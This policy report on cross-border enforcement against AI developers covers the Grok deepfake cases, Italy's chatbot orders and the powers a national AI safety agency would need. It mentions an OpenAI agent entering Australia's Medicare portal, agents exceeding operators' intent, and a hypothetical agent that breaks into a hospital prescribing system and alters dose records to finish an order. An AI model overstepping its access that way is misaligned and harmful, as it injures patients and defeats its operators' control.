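French prosecutors were already investigating X when they added the Grok images to the case. They invited Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, to voluntary interviews on 20 April, but Musk did not appear, The Next Web (2026) reported. Two days earlier, the Wall Street Journal had reported that the US Justice Department had refused to help because it considered the investigation political. The prosecutors said they knew of no letter refusing help (CP24's *Paris prosecutors reject accusation in rift with Musk over X probe* (2026)), but an xAI official publicly thanked the department for the refusal, according to Brussels Signal (2026).

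The case went on without American help. On 6 May the Paris prosecutor's office (2026) opened a judicial investigation and asked the judges to charge Musk, Yaccarino and three companies. If they do not appear, the judges can issue a warrant that has the same effect as a charge. The prosecutors had also shared parts of the file with the attorneys general of California and New York. This is useful when the company's home country is federal, because a state official may be willing to act when the national government is not.

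The quickest binding order in Europe came from a lawsuit by Offlimits, a Dutch charity that had concluded regulators were too slow, according to Jahangir (2026), in *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content*. X and xAI told the Amsterdam court that they had added filters, but the charity produced screenshots showing that Grok still made sexual deepfakes. The judges held that the companies had failed to show their safeguards worked. X may not offer Grok on its platform while people can still use it to make such images (Golunova, 2026, *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes*). The penalty is €100,000 a day up to €10 million, so a company that ignored the order would reach the limit in 100 days and then pay nothing more unless the court set a new penalty.

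Offlimits (2026), which won the case, argues that the order applies everywhere in practice because Grok does not check where the person in a picture lives. An order that protects a country's residents is easier to defend than one that controls what people in other countries may see. An Australian judge refused to grant the second kind of order against X in 2024.

#### Did the response fail for lack of coordination?

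Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* (2026) argues that each country acted alone, that none could compel action outside its borders, and that xAI restricted Grok's images only where they were illegal. The article proposes a network of AI safety institutes that would exchange data on incidents within 24 to 48 hours.

The dates support a more favourable view of the governments' actions. Lawfare, an American legal publication, describes Musk as dismissive at first and notes that real safeguards arrived two weeks into the controversy, after the blocks and investigations had begun. Pressure from several authorities at once, without any joint plan, apparently got results within days, and no single investigation has achieved as much since.

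The images were public and regulators on three continents reacted within a week, so a faster alert would not have helped much. The lack of coordination did more damage later, when regulators had to judge whether X's safeguards worked. Malaysia lifted its block after X confirmed that it had acted. Three days later, a European Commission official said X's measures had not convinced the Commission, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X over sexually explicit images*. If these authorities had agreed on one test and kept their restrictions until Grok passed it, X would have had a stronger reason to fix the tool properly.

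They would also have needed a way to share evidence, which the Global Online Safety Regulators Network does not give its members. In Tech Policy Press' *Regulators Are Going After Grok and X Just Not Together*, an Ofcom spokesperson said that national laws and limits on information sharing shape how members work together.

### What a host regulator can use alone

#### A local representative

The EU's AI Act requires a foreign developer to appoint a local representative in writing before offering a general-purpose model in the EU. Besides accepting notices, the representative checks that the developer has prepared the required technical documents, keeps copies for ten years and gives them to the EU's AI Office on request. If it believes the developer is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt unless the model is among the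 most capable.

Brazil was able to enforce such a rule against X because X was losing a large market. In August 2024 X closed its Brazilian office after refusing court orders to block certain accounts. Supreme Court justice Alexandre de Moraes told X to name a representative, and when it did not, he ordered internet providers to block the service nationwide. X then named a representative, blocked the accounts and paid its fines, and the court restored the service on 8 October, after more than five weeks. A company with few users in Brazil might have stayed away.

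Even when a company has a local office, there can be disputes about who is responsible. In its earlier case against X, the European Commission (2026) needed a whole section of its decision to determine which company provides X in the EU.

#### Access that depends on testing

A regulator can refuse to let a product onto the market until the developer proves it is safe. This reverses the usual burden of proof, so the regulator no longer has to obtain evidence from abroad to show that the product is dangerous. The Amsterdam court did something similar when it barred Grok from X until the companies fixed it.

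China has the longest record of assessing AI before launch. Since August 2023 it has required developers of public chatbots that could influence opinion to pass a security assessment and register first. Hundreds of services have done so. But the assessment also checks for politically unwelcome answers, and leading American chatbots are not officially available there. A small country that demanded its own tests could lose services too, and it would need staff able to judge the results.

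#### Orders to other companies

Even a company with no local office depends on other firms that have one. App stores distribute its product, payment firms collect its money, hosting companies run its servers and internet providers connect its users. In serious cases, Britain's regulator, Ofcom, can ask a court to order such firms to stop serving a website. It can also fine the company that runs the website up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

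Payment firms may have the most influence. In December 2020 Visa and Mastercard stopped processing payments on the pornography site Pornhub after the New York Times reported that it hosted videos of abuse, and within days the site removed most of its videos. The card companies acted voluntarily, but the result shows how powerful a legal order to do the same could be. Removal from app stores has more effect on a service that people use only through a phone app than on one they can also use in a browser. US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X from their app stores, but both kept it.

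Such orders are suited to the many small sites that ignore regulators. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found deepfake pornography linked to one in six of the women. Most of the harm was on small, often offshore sites, but the EU's strictest duties apply only to the largest platforms. They recommend duties for app stores, payment firms, hosts and the companies that register web addresses. Search engines matter too, because records of some seized sites still appeared in search results.

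#### Blocking

A regulator can block a service by ordering internet providers to stop connecting local users to it. It can do this within a day, without help from the home country. Before restoring access to Grok, Indonesia required X to promise in writing to comply with national law (Carmona, 2026, *Indonesia restores conditional access to Grok AI following X Corp commitment*). Blocking has a good record of getting companies to negotiate but a weaker record of making products safe, because a regulator under pressure to restore a popular service may accept a promise it cannot check.

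#### Public purchasing

A government can stop buying a product or ban it from official devices without finding that anyone broke the law. Australia banned the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek from official devices in February 2025. Such a ban protects only public bodies and their data, but a developer may change its behaviour to keep a large government contract. Governments do not always follow their own rules, however. Lawfare reports that US agencies continued to use Grok despite federal guidance to reassess AI systems that present a serious risk.

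#### Liability of local businesses

A *deployer* is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work, such as a bank with a chatbot on its website. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discounted fare. The tribunal needed nothing from the chatbot's developer. If deployers expect to pay for such mistakes, they will ask developers for test results and guarantees that a regulator could not obtain itself.

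New EU product liability rules use a similar approach. They cover software that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, and they let an injured person claim against the importer or representative of a manufacturer outside the EU. But local businesses may have to pay for faults they could not see or repair. Liability for deployers would also have done little about Grok, because its users dealt directly with X.

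### Italy's actions against chatbots

Italy's data protection authority has used emergency orders against AI companies more often than most regulators. In 2023, one of these orders led OpenAI to change ChatGPT in about four weeks, without help from the United States. On 30 March, the authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, citing weak privacy information and the lack of an age check. OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy almost immediately. It restored the service on 28 April with clearer privacy notices, a form for people who did not want OpenAI to train on their data, and a question about age.

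The block gave the authority influence over OpenAI, but it did not keep determined users away from ChatGPT. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared the work of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days of the ban and then recovered, and Italians' use of tools for bypassing internet restrictions rose.

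The authority had less success with DeepSeek in January 2025. It asked the developer what personal data the app collected, and the next day the app was no longer in the Italian stores. The authority then ordered a block. But removing an app from a store does not delete it from people's phones, and DeepSeek had already published its model for anyone to download. In October 2025 the authority also acted against Clothoff, an undressing app run from the British Virgin Islands.

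The Standard's *Elon Musk's Grok faces global scrutiny for sexualised AI deepfakes* reports that the authority warned that using Grok to make such images could break privacy law and sometimes criminal law. The authority had been freer to act against OpenAI in 2023 because OpenAI then had no European base. X's European base is in Ireland, so the Irish authority would normally lead a full case under the EU's one-stop shop. A local base therefore makes a company easier to reach, but it can leave most host regulators waiting for another country's regulator to act.

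### Why market size matters

A group of regulators gains most of its influence from making the same demand. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer earns $5 million a year in a small country whose regulator demands safeguards costing $12 million a year. The developer will probably leave. If three such countries demand the same safeguards, the developer would lose $15 million a year by leaving them all, so it does better to spend the $12 million and stay. But if each country demands different safeguards at $12 million each, the total is $36 million and the developer leaves all three.

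A regulator needs less influence when the change it wants is easy for the company to make. X could limit the images Grok generated without rebuilding the model, which may be why countries with modest markets got a response. The company's attitude matters too. Italy and South Korea are roughly similar in size, but DeepSeek told Italy that Italian law did not apply, while in South Korea it suspended downloads, revised its privacy policy and returned to app stores after about ten weeks.

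The EU is the most developed group of this kind. Estonia, with about 1.4 million people, enforces rules that a developer must meet to sell to 450 million. Countries that don't share laws can cooperate more simply. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines, which together have more than 400 million people, all blocked Grok in January 2026 but made separate arrangements to restore it. They could instead have agreed on a single list of demands, one test in their main languages and a promise that none would restore access early, while each still acted under its own law.

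Small countries already share work in other fields. The Caribbean Public Health Agency reviews medicines for governments in its region, which then make their own decisions. A group of small countries could likewise pay for one team to test AI models. The home government would also find it harder to single out one member for trade retaliation. But a company can weaken the group by offering one member early access or investment to abandon the shared position.

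### What acting alone costs

People lose useful services when a regulator blocks a product, and sometimes when it only threatens to. In 2024 Meta withheld some new AI models from Europe and Apple delayed features there. Both blamed uncertainty over EU rules. Companies have an interest in exaggerating that uncertainty, but the delays were real. Users who get around a block may also end up worse off, since some use free VPNs that collect their data.

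Blocking a whole platform stops far more lawful speech than unlawful content. About 20 million Brazilians lost access to X because of a dispute over a small number of accounts, and the court threatened heavy daily fines for anyone who used a VPN to reach it. Pressure on intermediaries is less visible but can also suppress lawful content. In July 2025 itch.io, a site for independent video games, hid all its adult games after payment firms raised concerns, although many of the games were legal. ITIF's *Ten Ways Policymakers Should Respond to the Grok Bikini Fiasco* (2026) is therefore too optimistic when it recommends encouraging payment firms, advertisers and hosts to refuse exploitative services, partly on the grounds that this avoids new restrictions on speech. A court order that names a particular service and allows an appeal carries less risk to lawful speech than informal pressure.

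These tools have little effect on a model that people have already downloaded, because it runs without an app store, an internet connection or an account that the developer could close. A regulator can still act against websites that distribute such models or sell what people make with them. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models that imitate real people, partly because of pressure from payment firms. The ban made new copies harder to find, but copies people had already downloaded still work.

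## What powers and duties would a national technology safety agency need to support cross-border enforcement?

To support enforcement across borders, a national technology safety agency mainly needs permission to share confidential files with foreign regulators and the power to collect evidence for them. It also needs staff who can act on a warning at any hour, and clear grounds for refusing improper requests. The EU's AI Office has some of these powers, the British and American testing institutes have almost none, and Australia is still designing its regulator.

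### What existing and planned bodies can do

| Body | Powers over developers | What it can do for a foreign regulator |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | None; it tests models with developers' agreement | Share methods, and any results that developers allow it to share |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | None; it also relies on voluntary agreements | The same |
| EU AI Office | Demand information and evaluate models; the European Commission, to which it belongs, can restrict models and impose fines | Share confidential information under an agreed arrangement, but not collect evidence only for a foreign case |
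| Australia's planned AI safety regulator | Penalise companies that fail to report incidents, refuse independent checks or neglect security | Nothing announced |

Developers cooperate with the British institute voluntarily, so it cannot count on seeing a new model before release or hearing about an incident. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the UK's rules, including the lack of legal powers to get access to models, require incident reports and halt a deployment. None of these gaps relates to helping foreign regulators. The committee is separately collecting evidence on a global AI safety convention, but even if ministers signed one, the institute could still lack the legal power to send a file abroad.

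*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes an amendment to a cyber security bill, proposed in October, that would let British ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and impose sanctions. The bill could cover a developer if, for example, a British energy company used its model. Smith objects that Parliament had little time to examine the amendment and that Britain depends on foreign models. Smith also cites research finding that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. Stricter rules may explain part of that difference, but Britain had delays even without a general AI law. Britain would still need other countries' cooperation under the amendment, because its inspectors could not enter an office in California without American consent.

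CAISI has no power over developers either. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar et al., 2026) notes that the United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute. A foreign regulator that needs an American developer's documents would do better to ask the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can compel evidence for foreign agencies under the SAFE WEB Act.

The EU's AI Office is the strongest of the four. Under the AI Act it can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and test the models itself, using the source code if necessary. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the office can demand information only to check compliance with EU law, so it could not collect a developer's records just because a Brazilian regulator needed them for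 a case under Brazilian law.

#### Australia's planned regulator

On 10 November 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced an AI safety regulator and six duties for frontier AI companies. *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (So, 2026) lists the duties: companies must keep their models secure throughout development and use, identify and reduce major risks, tell the government about incidents, allow independent assessments, publish a safety framework, and adapt as standards change.

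The regulator could impose "significant penalties" on companies that break these duties, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). White reports in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* that the Australian AI Safety Institute would assess the models and give the regulator technical help in monitoring compliance. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that a parliamentary inquiry had gone further, asking for independent experts to be placed inside leading companies and for security agencies to get early access to new models as a condition of training those models in Australia.

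The government plans to introduce the bill in 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). Whether it covers a case like the Medicare one will depend on its wording. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) describes duties for companies that want to operate in Australia. OpenAI does operate there, but the agent that entered the Medicare portal was an internal experiment. A reporting duty would cover such a case if it applied to any incident that affects Australia, rather than only to incidents involving products on sale there. Albanese did not directly answer when asked whether the incident would have broken the proposed laws.

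Ministers have mostly described companies' obligations to the Australian government and said little about what the regulator could do for other countries. Ayres (2025), the industry minister, did include work with other governments among the AI Safety Institute's tasks. Parliament could also add the AI regulator to a 1992 law on mutual assistance in business regulation. Under that law, some Australian regulators, including the competition and companies regulators, can compel evidence for foreign counterparts if the Attorney-General approves.

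#### Does a host regulator have enough hold over developers?

Anna-Maria Arabia, who heads the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, said the regulator would be effective only if Australia joined the frontier AI supply chain, for instance by attracting the computing centres that train models. PM&C's review of the Medicare incident similarly recommends encouraging frontier developers to set up research, training and safety work in Australia to give the government more leverage over them.

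Arabia is partly right, because a company with staff and buildings in a country finds it harder to ignore that country's regulator. But a local presence isn't the only source of leverage. In 2023, when OpenAI had no European base, Italy got it to make changes by threatening its access to Italian users. Even if a company had a data centre near Sydney, the engineers and internal messages that investigators need might stay in San Francisco. A government trying to attract a company's investment may also be slow to fine it, so the regulator, not a minister, should decide whether to impose a penalty.

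### An information gateway

An *information gateway* is a legal provision that lets an agency pass confidential information to a foreign counterpart on stated conditions. Britain's Enterprise Act 2002, which covers consumer protection among other fields, is a useful model.

Before sending information abroad, a British authority must consider whether the matter is serious enough, whether the other country protects defendants against self-incrimination, whether it protects personal data, and whether the two countries have arrangements to help each other.

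An information-sharing gateway for AI should define its purpose by the danger being investigated, for example "to investigate serious harm, or a serious risk of harm, to people or essential services". If legislators instead required the foreign law to resemble their own, an agency in a country with no AI statute could share almost nothing. Legislators must also choose who can receive information. A list of approved countries gives officials certainty but tends to leave out small and poor ones, while judging each request separately is fairer but slower. The agency could share quickly with listed countries and fully check each request from the others.

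#### Espionage and censorship

A foreign government could realistically use a gateway to steal a developer's secrets or find its own critics, and the agency's good intentions would not prevent this. The law could forbid the agency from sending model weights abroad, since no ordinary investigation requires a foreign regulator to have a complete copy of the model. For other secrets, the agency could send its findings first and release the underlying documents only if the foreign regulator explains why the findings are not enough.

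Censorship is harder to guard against because a single request can be partly proper and partly improper. Suppose a government asks for all the "extremist" answers a chatbot gave its citizens, and uses the word for both bomb instructions and criticism of the president. The agency could supply the answers containing bomb instructions, with users' names removed, and refuse the rest.

The law should require the agency to refuse to share information when there is a real risk that the recipient will use it to punish peaceful expression, persecute a group, or try someone without basic fairness. It should permit, but not require, refusal for weaker reasons, such as cost or a pending case at home. A minister might be allowed to block a transfer on security grounds, but never to order one that the agency has refused on rights grounds. An agency could still invoke rights to shield a local company, so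 it should have to give the foreign regulator written reasons for refusing.

### Power to compel evidence for a foreign agency

An information-sharing gateway covers only what the agency already holds. To help with a new case, the agency also needs the power to demand documents and interviews on another regulator's behalf.

An Act passed in 2000 allows British financial regulators to help foreign regulators on request. In deciding whether to help, they may consider whether the other country would do the same for them, how serious the case is, and whether the alleged breach has a close parallel in British law. They can also ask the foreign regulator to contribute to the cost.

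The word "may" is important because, if the law required a close parallel, a British regulator could not help a country whose AI duties went further than Britain's. Most countries have few AI duties so far, so this requirement would rule out much of the help that host regulators need.

A government could misuse this power to burden a competitor with demands, so the agency should accept only requests that describe the suspected conduct and the documents needed. The company should also be able to ask a court to narrow a demand. A court dispute can last months, so the agency also needs the power to order a company, on the first day, to preserve its records. Because a preservation order gives the foreign regulator no information, it is easy to justify before anyone has examined the request in detail.

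Criminal law may offer a second route. The Australian review suggests a "failure to prevent" offence for developers that do not take reasonable steps to stop their models from doing harm. AI researcher Toby Walsh, in a Guardian quote cited by Bot Mutiny, supports criminal liability because he thinks the companies are too rich for fines to hurt them. The offence would also help across borders because Australian investigators could use legal assistance treaties without having to show that anyone intended the harm. A country with no similar offence might still refuse to assist.

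### Protection for material from abroad

Foreign regulators will not send secret reports to an agency if a journalist or a rival company can obtain them through a freedom of information request. The law should exempt these reports from such requests and, unless the sender consents, forbid staff to use them for another purpose and keep them from the country's own intelligence services.

Two exceptions are necessary. A company accused of an offence must be able to see the evidence against it, and the agency must be able to warn the public of an immediate danger. Public warnings will cause disputes, because the sender may want silence until its own investigation is finished. Where lives are at risk, the law should require the agency to consult the sender but not to wait for its consent.

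A broad exemption can also hide the agency's own mistakes. A parliamentary committee or an ombudsman could inspect the files in confidence, as similar bodies do for intelligence agencies in several countries. Because the agency would hold many companies' secrets in one place, it would be a valuable target for hackers, which is a good reason to delete files when a case ends.

### A contact point staffed day and night

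*Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the Australian minister Tony Burke as saying that AI has cut the time it takes to exploit a security flaw from about two and a half years to about ten hours. OpenAI's email waited in a Medicare inbox for almost 36 hours, which, if Burke is right, is more than three times as long as an attacker would have needed.

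Staffing one desk around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, or about five people working 40-hour weeks, allowing for leave and training. A small country could have its cyber emergency team run the desk and keep an AI specialist on call. The officer on duty should be able to order a company to preserve records and to alert affected countries without a minister's approval, because an alert that needs it may arrive late or not at all. Acting this quickly will lead to some false alarms.

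The duty to warn should also apply to the agency's own experiments. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, told Parliament in September that the AI Security Institute was among the organisations that had reported agents acting beyond what their operators intended (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*). An institute that tests dangerous agents may cause an incident abroad, and another body should then investigate it.

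### Memoranda and joint investigations

The agency should have the authority to sign non-binding memoranda with foreign counterparts itself, after notifying the foreign ministry, and a duty to publish them. Without this authority, a simple agreement on whom to call can take a year to get government approval.

Agencies are tempted to promise more than their laws allow. The securities regulators' memorandum avoids this by requiring each regulator to prove that it has the necessary powers before it joins. AI agencies could show their powers by attaching the relevant sections of their statutes to any memorandum they sign.

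A joint investigation needs legal powers as well as a memorandum. British law lets a foreign financial regulator's representative take part in an interview conducted by a British investigator, provided the information will have safeguards equivalent to Britain's. AI investigators would benefit a lot from the same arrangement, because an engineer's answer about how a model was trained usually leads to another question. The foreign representative should be subject to local secrecy laws and have no power to compel anyone. The agencies must also agree beforehand who may use the transcript.

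### Power to rely on foreign tests, and to stop

The agency should be able to use a foreign laboratory's test as evidence without repeating it. The law should say that the agency "may take account of" foreign results, not that it "must accept" them. It should also specify that each result applies only to the version and settings the laboratory tested.

The agency's power to stop relying on a test is as important as its power to rely on one. When new evidence casts doubt on a test, the agency should be able to stop relying on it the same day and restrict the product for a short period, perhaps 30 days, with a court deciding on any extension. Aviation authorities in other countries took similar action when they grounded the Boeing 737 MAX before the American regulator did.

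Relying on foreign tests can erode the agency's own skills. Repeating even one in ten, chosen at random, keeps its staff in practice and gives it some chance of catching a careless laboratory. Suppose a laboratory gets one test in five wrong and a repeat always reveals the error. If the agency repeated five of the laboratory's 50 tests, it would have about a 67% chance of finding at least one error (1 − 0.8⁵).

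### Staff exchanges

Exchanges between regulators let officials learn what a foreign law allows and whom to call. They also help with a shortage of specialists. When Australia announced its regulator, the Australian Computer Society asked where the regulator would find people to test models and investigate incidents, and called for clear requirements on their skills.

Staff exchanges with companies, which PM&C's review recommends exploring, are riskier. Seconded staff may come to see problems as the company does, or hope for a job there. Even without secondments, an institute that depends on developers' goodwill has a reason not to offend them. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes that institute as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grow.

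Close ties with a foreign agency can weaken independence as well, if officials hesitate to contradict colleagues whose help they will soon need. The agency could bar anyone who has worked at a company from that company's cases for two years, and send foreign test results to staff who have no part in the exchange. These rules would keep a small agency from using some of its best people on some cases. Separating testers from enforcers, as Australia plans to do, also helps, but only if the testers must report their findings to the enforcers.

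### Help for countries without testers

Public bodies can usually spend money only on the purposes set out in their governing law. Unless that law includes helping foreign regulators, auditors may question a manager who assigns staff to test a model for Kenya's regulator.

The agency could set aside a fixed share of its testers' time for cross-border work. In a hypothetical agency with 100 testers, a 5% share would equal five full-time people. If each works 44 weeks a year and a test takes ten weeks of one person's time, they could complete 22 tests a year. A fixed share protects this work from domestic pressure but also limits it, so the agency needs a rule for choosing which tests to run, such as giving priority to products already used in hospitals or schools.

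The requesting country should help design the test and grade the answers, since it knows its languages and how people there use the product. It should also get the full test record, not just a score. A government that provides free tests can withhold them when it dislikes how the recipient votes at the UN, so small countries would be safer with two providers.

### Public reporting of requests

Each year the agency should publish how many requests it made and received, which countries were involved, how many it refused and on what grounds, and how long it took to answer. Few existing arrangements include this much public reporting.

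These figures would show whether the agency was helping only its government's friends or using rights as an excuse to refuse requests, and would give legislators evidence when they decide whether to keep the powers. The agency would have to delay publishing some details, because an entry such as "one request from Fiji about a chatbot" could alert the company under investigation. It might also refuse difficult requests quickly to improve its average response time, so it should report the times for refusals separately.

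### One agency or several?

A new agency could duplicate the work of regulators that already deal with medical devices, privacy or consumer protection. Fraser (2026) lists safety priorities that Australian ministers announced in July, including AI in the workplace, privacy law, risks to consumers and a duty of care for digital services. Existing regulators work in most of these fields.

A country could therefore give the gateway and the evidence powers to its existing regulators instead of creating a new body. This would be cheaper, and is probably the better way to start for a country with few AI specialists. But no single regulator would be clearly responsible for a general-purpose model that causes harm in several fields, and a foreign regulator would have to guess which one to ask.

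If a government creates an agency, that agency could receive every foreign request. It would handle questions about general-purpose models itself and pass a question about a diagnostic tool, for example, to the medical device regulator within two working days. The sector regulator would still decide the matters referred to it. Australia plans some central coordination. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) describes an Office of AI in the prime minister's department that brings together AI work across government. A policy office can settle which regulator handles what, but it should not decide individual cases.

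### A hospital case, three ways

Suppose a developer in country A sells an AI agent online, and a company in country B uses it to manage medicine orders. On 1 March 2027, the agent fails to complete an order, finds a way into a hospital's prescribing system and changes 60 dose records so that the order goes through. The next day, two patients receive the wrong dose and are seriously injured. The hospital suspects a software fault and switches to paper. On 4 March, engineers in country A notice in their logs what the agent did.

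| Step | No such powers | Powers in A and B | Powers only in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| B learns that the agent was responsible | 26 March | 5 March | 5 March |
| The hospital secures its server logs | Never; its system overwrites them on 15 March | 5 March | 5 March |
| People in B stop using the faulty version | 30 March | 6 March | 6 March |
| B asks A's agency for the developer's test records | 29 March | 8 March | 8 March |
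| A's agency answers | 19 April: it refuses | 2 April: it sends the records | 22 March: it refuses |
| The agent returns to B | 12 April, without a test by B | 20 May, after a joint test | 14 June, after B's own tests |

#### Without the powers

The developer spends three weeks on an internal report and then emails the hospital. By then the server logs are gone. The developer withdraws the faulty version on 30 March and releases a repaired one on 12 April, and B has to take the developer's word that the repair works. A's agency wants to help, but its lawyers find that secrecy law forbids it to share the developer's files and that the developer has broken no law in A. B's police could request help under a legal assistance treaty if they can name a suspected crime. Nobody officially warns the other countries where companies use the same agent.

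#### With the powers in both countries

Both countries require an alert within 24 hours, so on 5 March the developer notifies both contact points. B's duty officer phones the hospital, which copies its logs. A's duty officer orders the developer to preserve its records and warns the other countries affected. The next day B suspends the agent for 30 days, and a court later extends the suspension.

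On 8 March, B's agency describes the incident and asks for the documents on all tests in which the agent changed records without permission. A's agency checks the request against its rights rules, finds no problem and demands the documents from the developer. The developer objects that some pages reveal how it trains its models, and a judge lets it remove them. B's agency receives the rest on 2 April. They show that the agent had altered records in a test in January and that a manager had approved its release anyway.

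In mid-April, officials from B attend interviews in A. The two agencies then test a repaired version on a copy of the hospital's system, in the language its staff use, and B lifts the suspension on 20 May. B fines the developer. Courts in A will not collect that fine, but the agency in A can bring its own case over the manager's decision.

#### With the powers only in B

The first days go as well as in the case where both countries had the powers, because the developer obeys B's reporting rule to keep its customers there. B secures the hospital's logs, suspends the agent and warns other countries itself, so patients in B are just as safe on 6 March.

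The investigation then slows down because A's agency has no gateway and refuses the request. The developer sends a summary of its tests that omits the January test. B's testers spend seven weeks reproducing the fault and more time checking the repair, so the agent returns 25 days later than it did with A's help. B never learns that a manager knew about the problem, and can fine the developer only for what it can prove with its own evidence.

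This outcome depends on the developer having customers to lose in B. If it sold nothing there and had only been testing the agent inside its own offices, as OpenAI was in the Medicare case, it could ignore B's reporting rule, and the hospital might again hear nothing until 26 March. A's law would need to include a duty to alert every country that a developer's systems affect, even where the developer does no business, because B could not secure the earlier warning by strengthening its own law.
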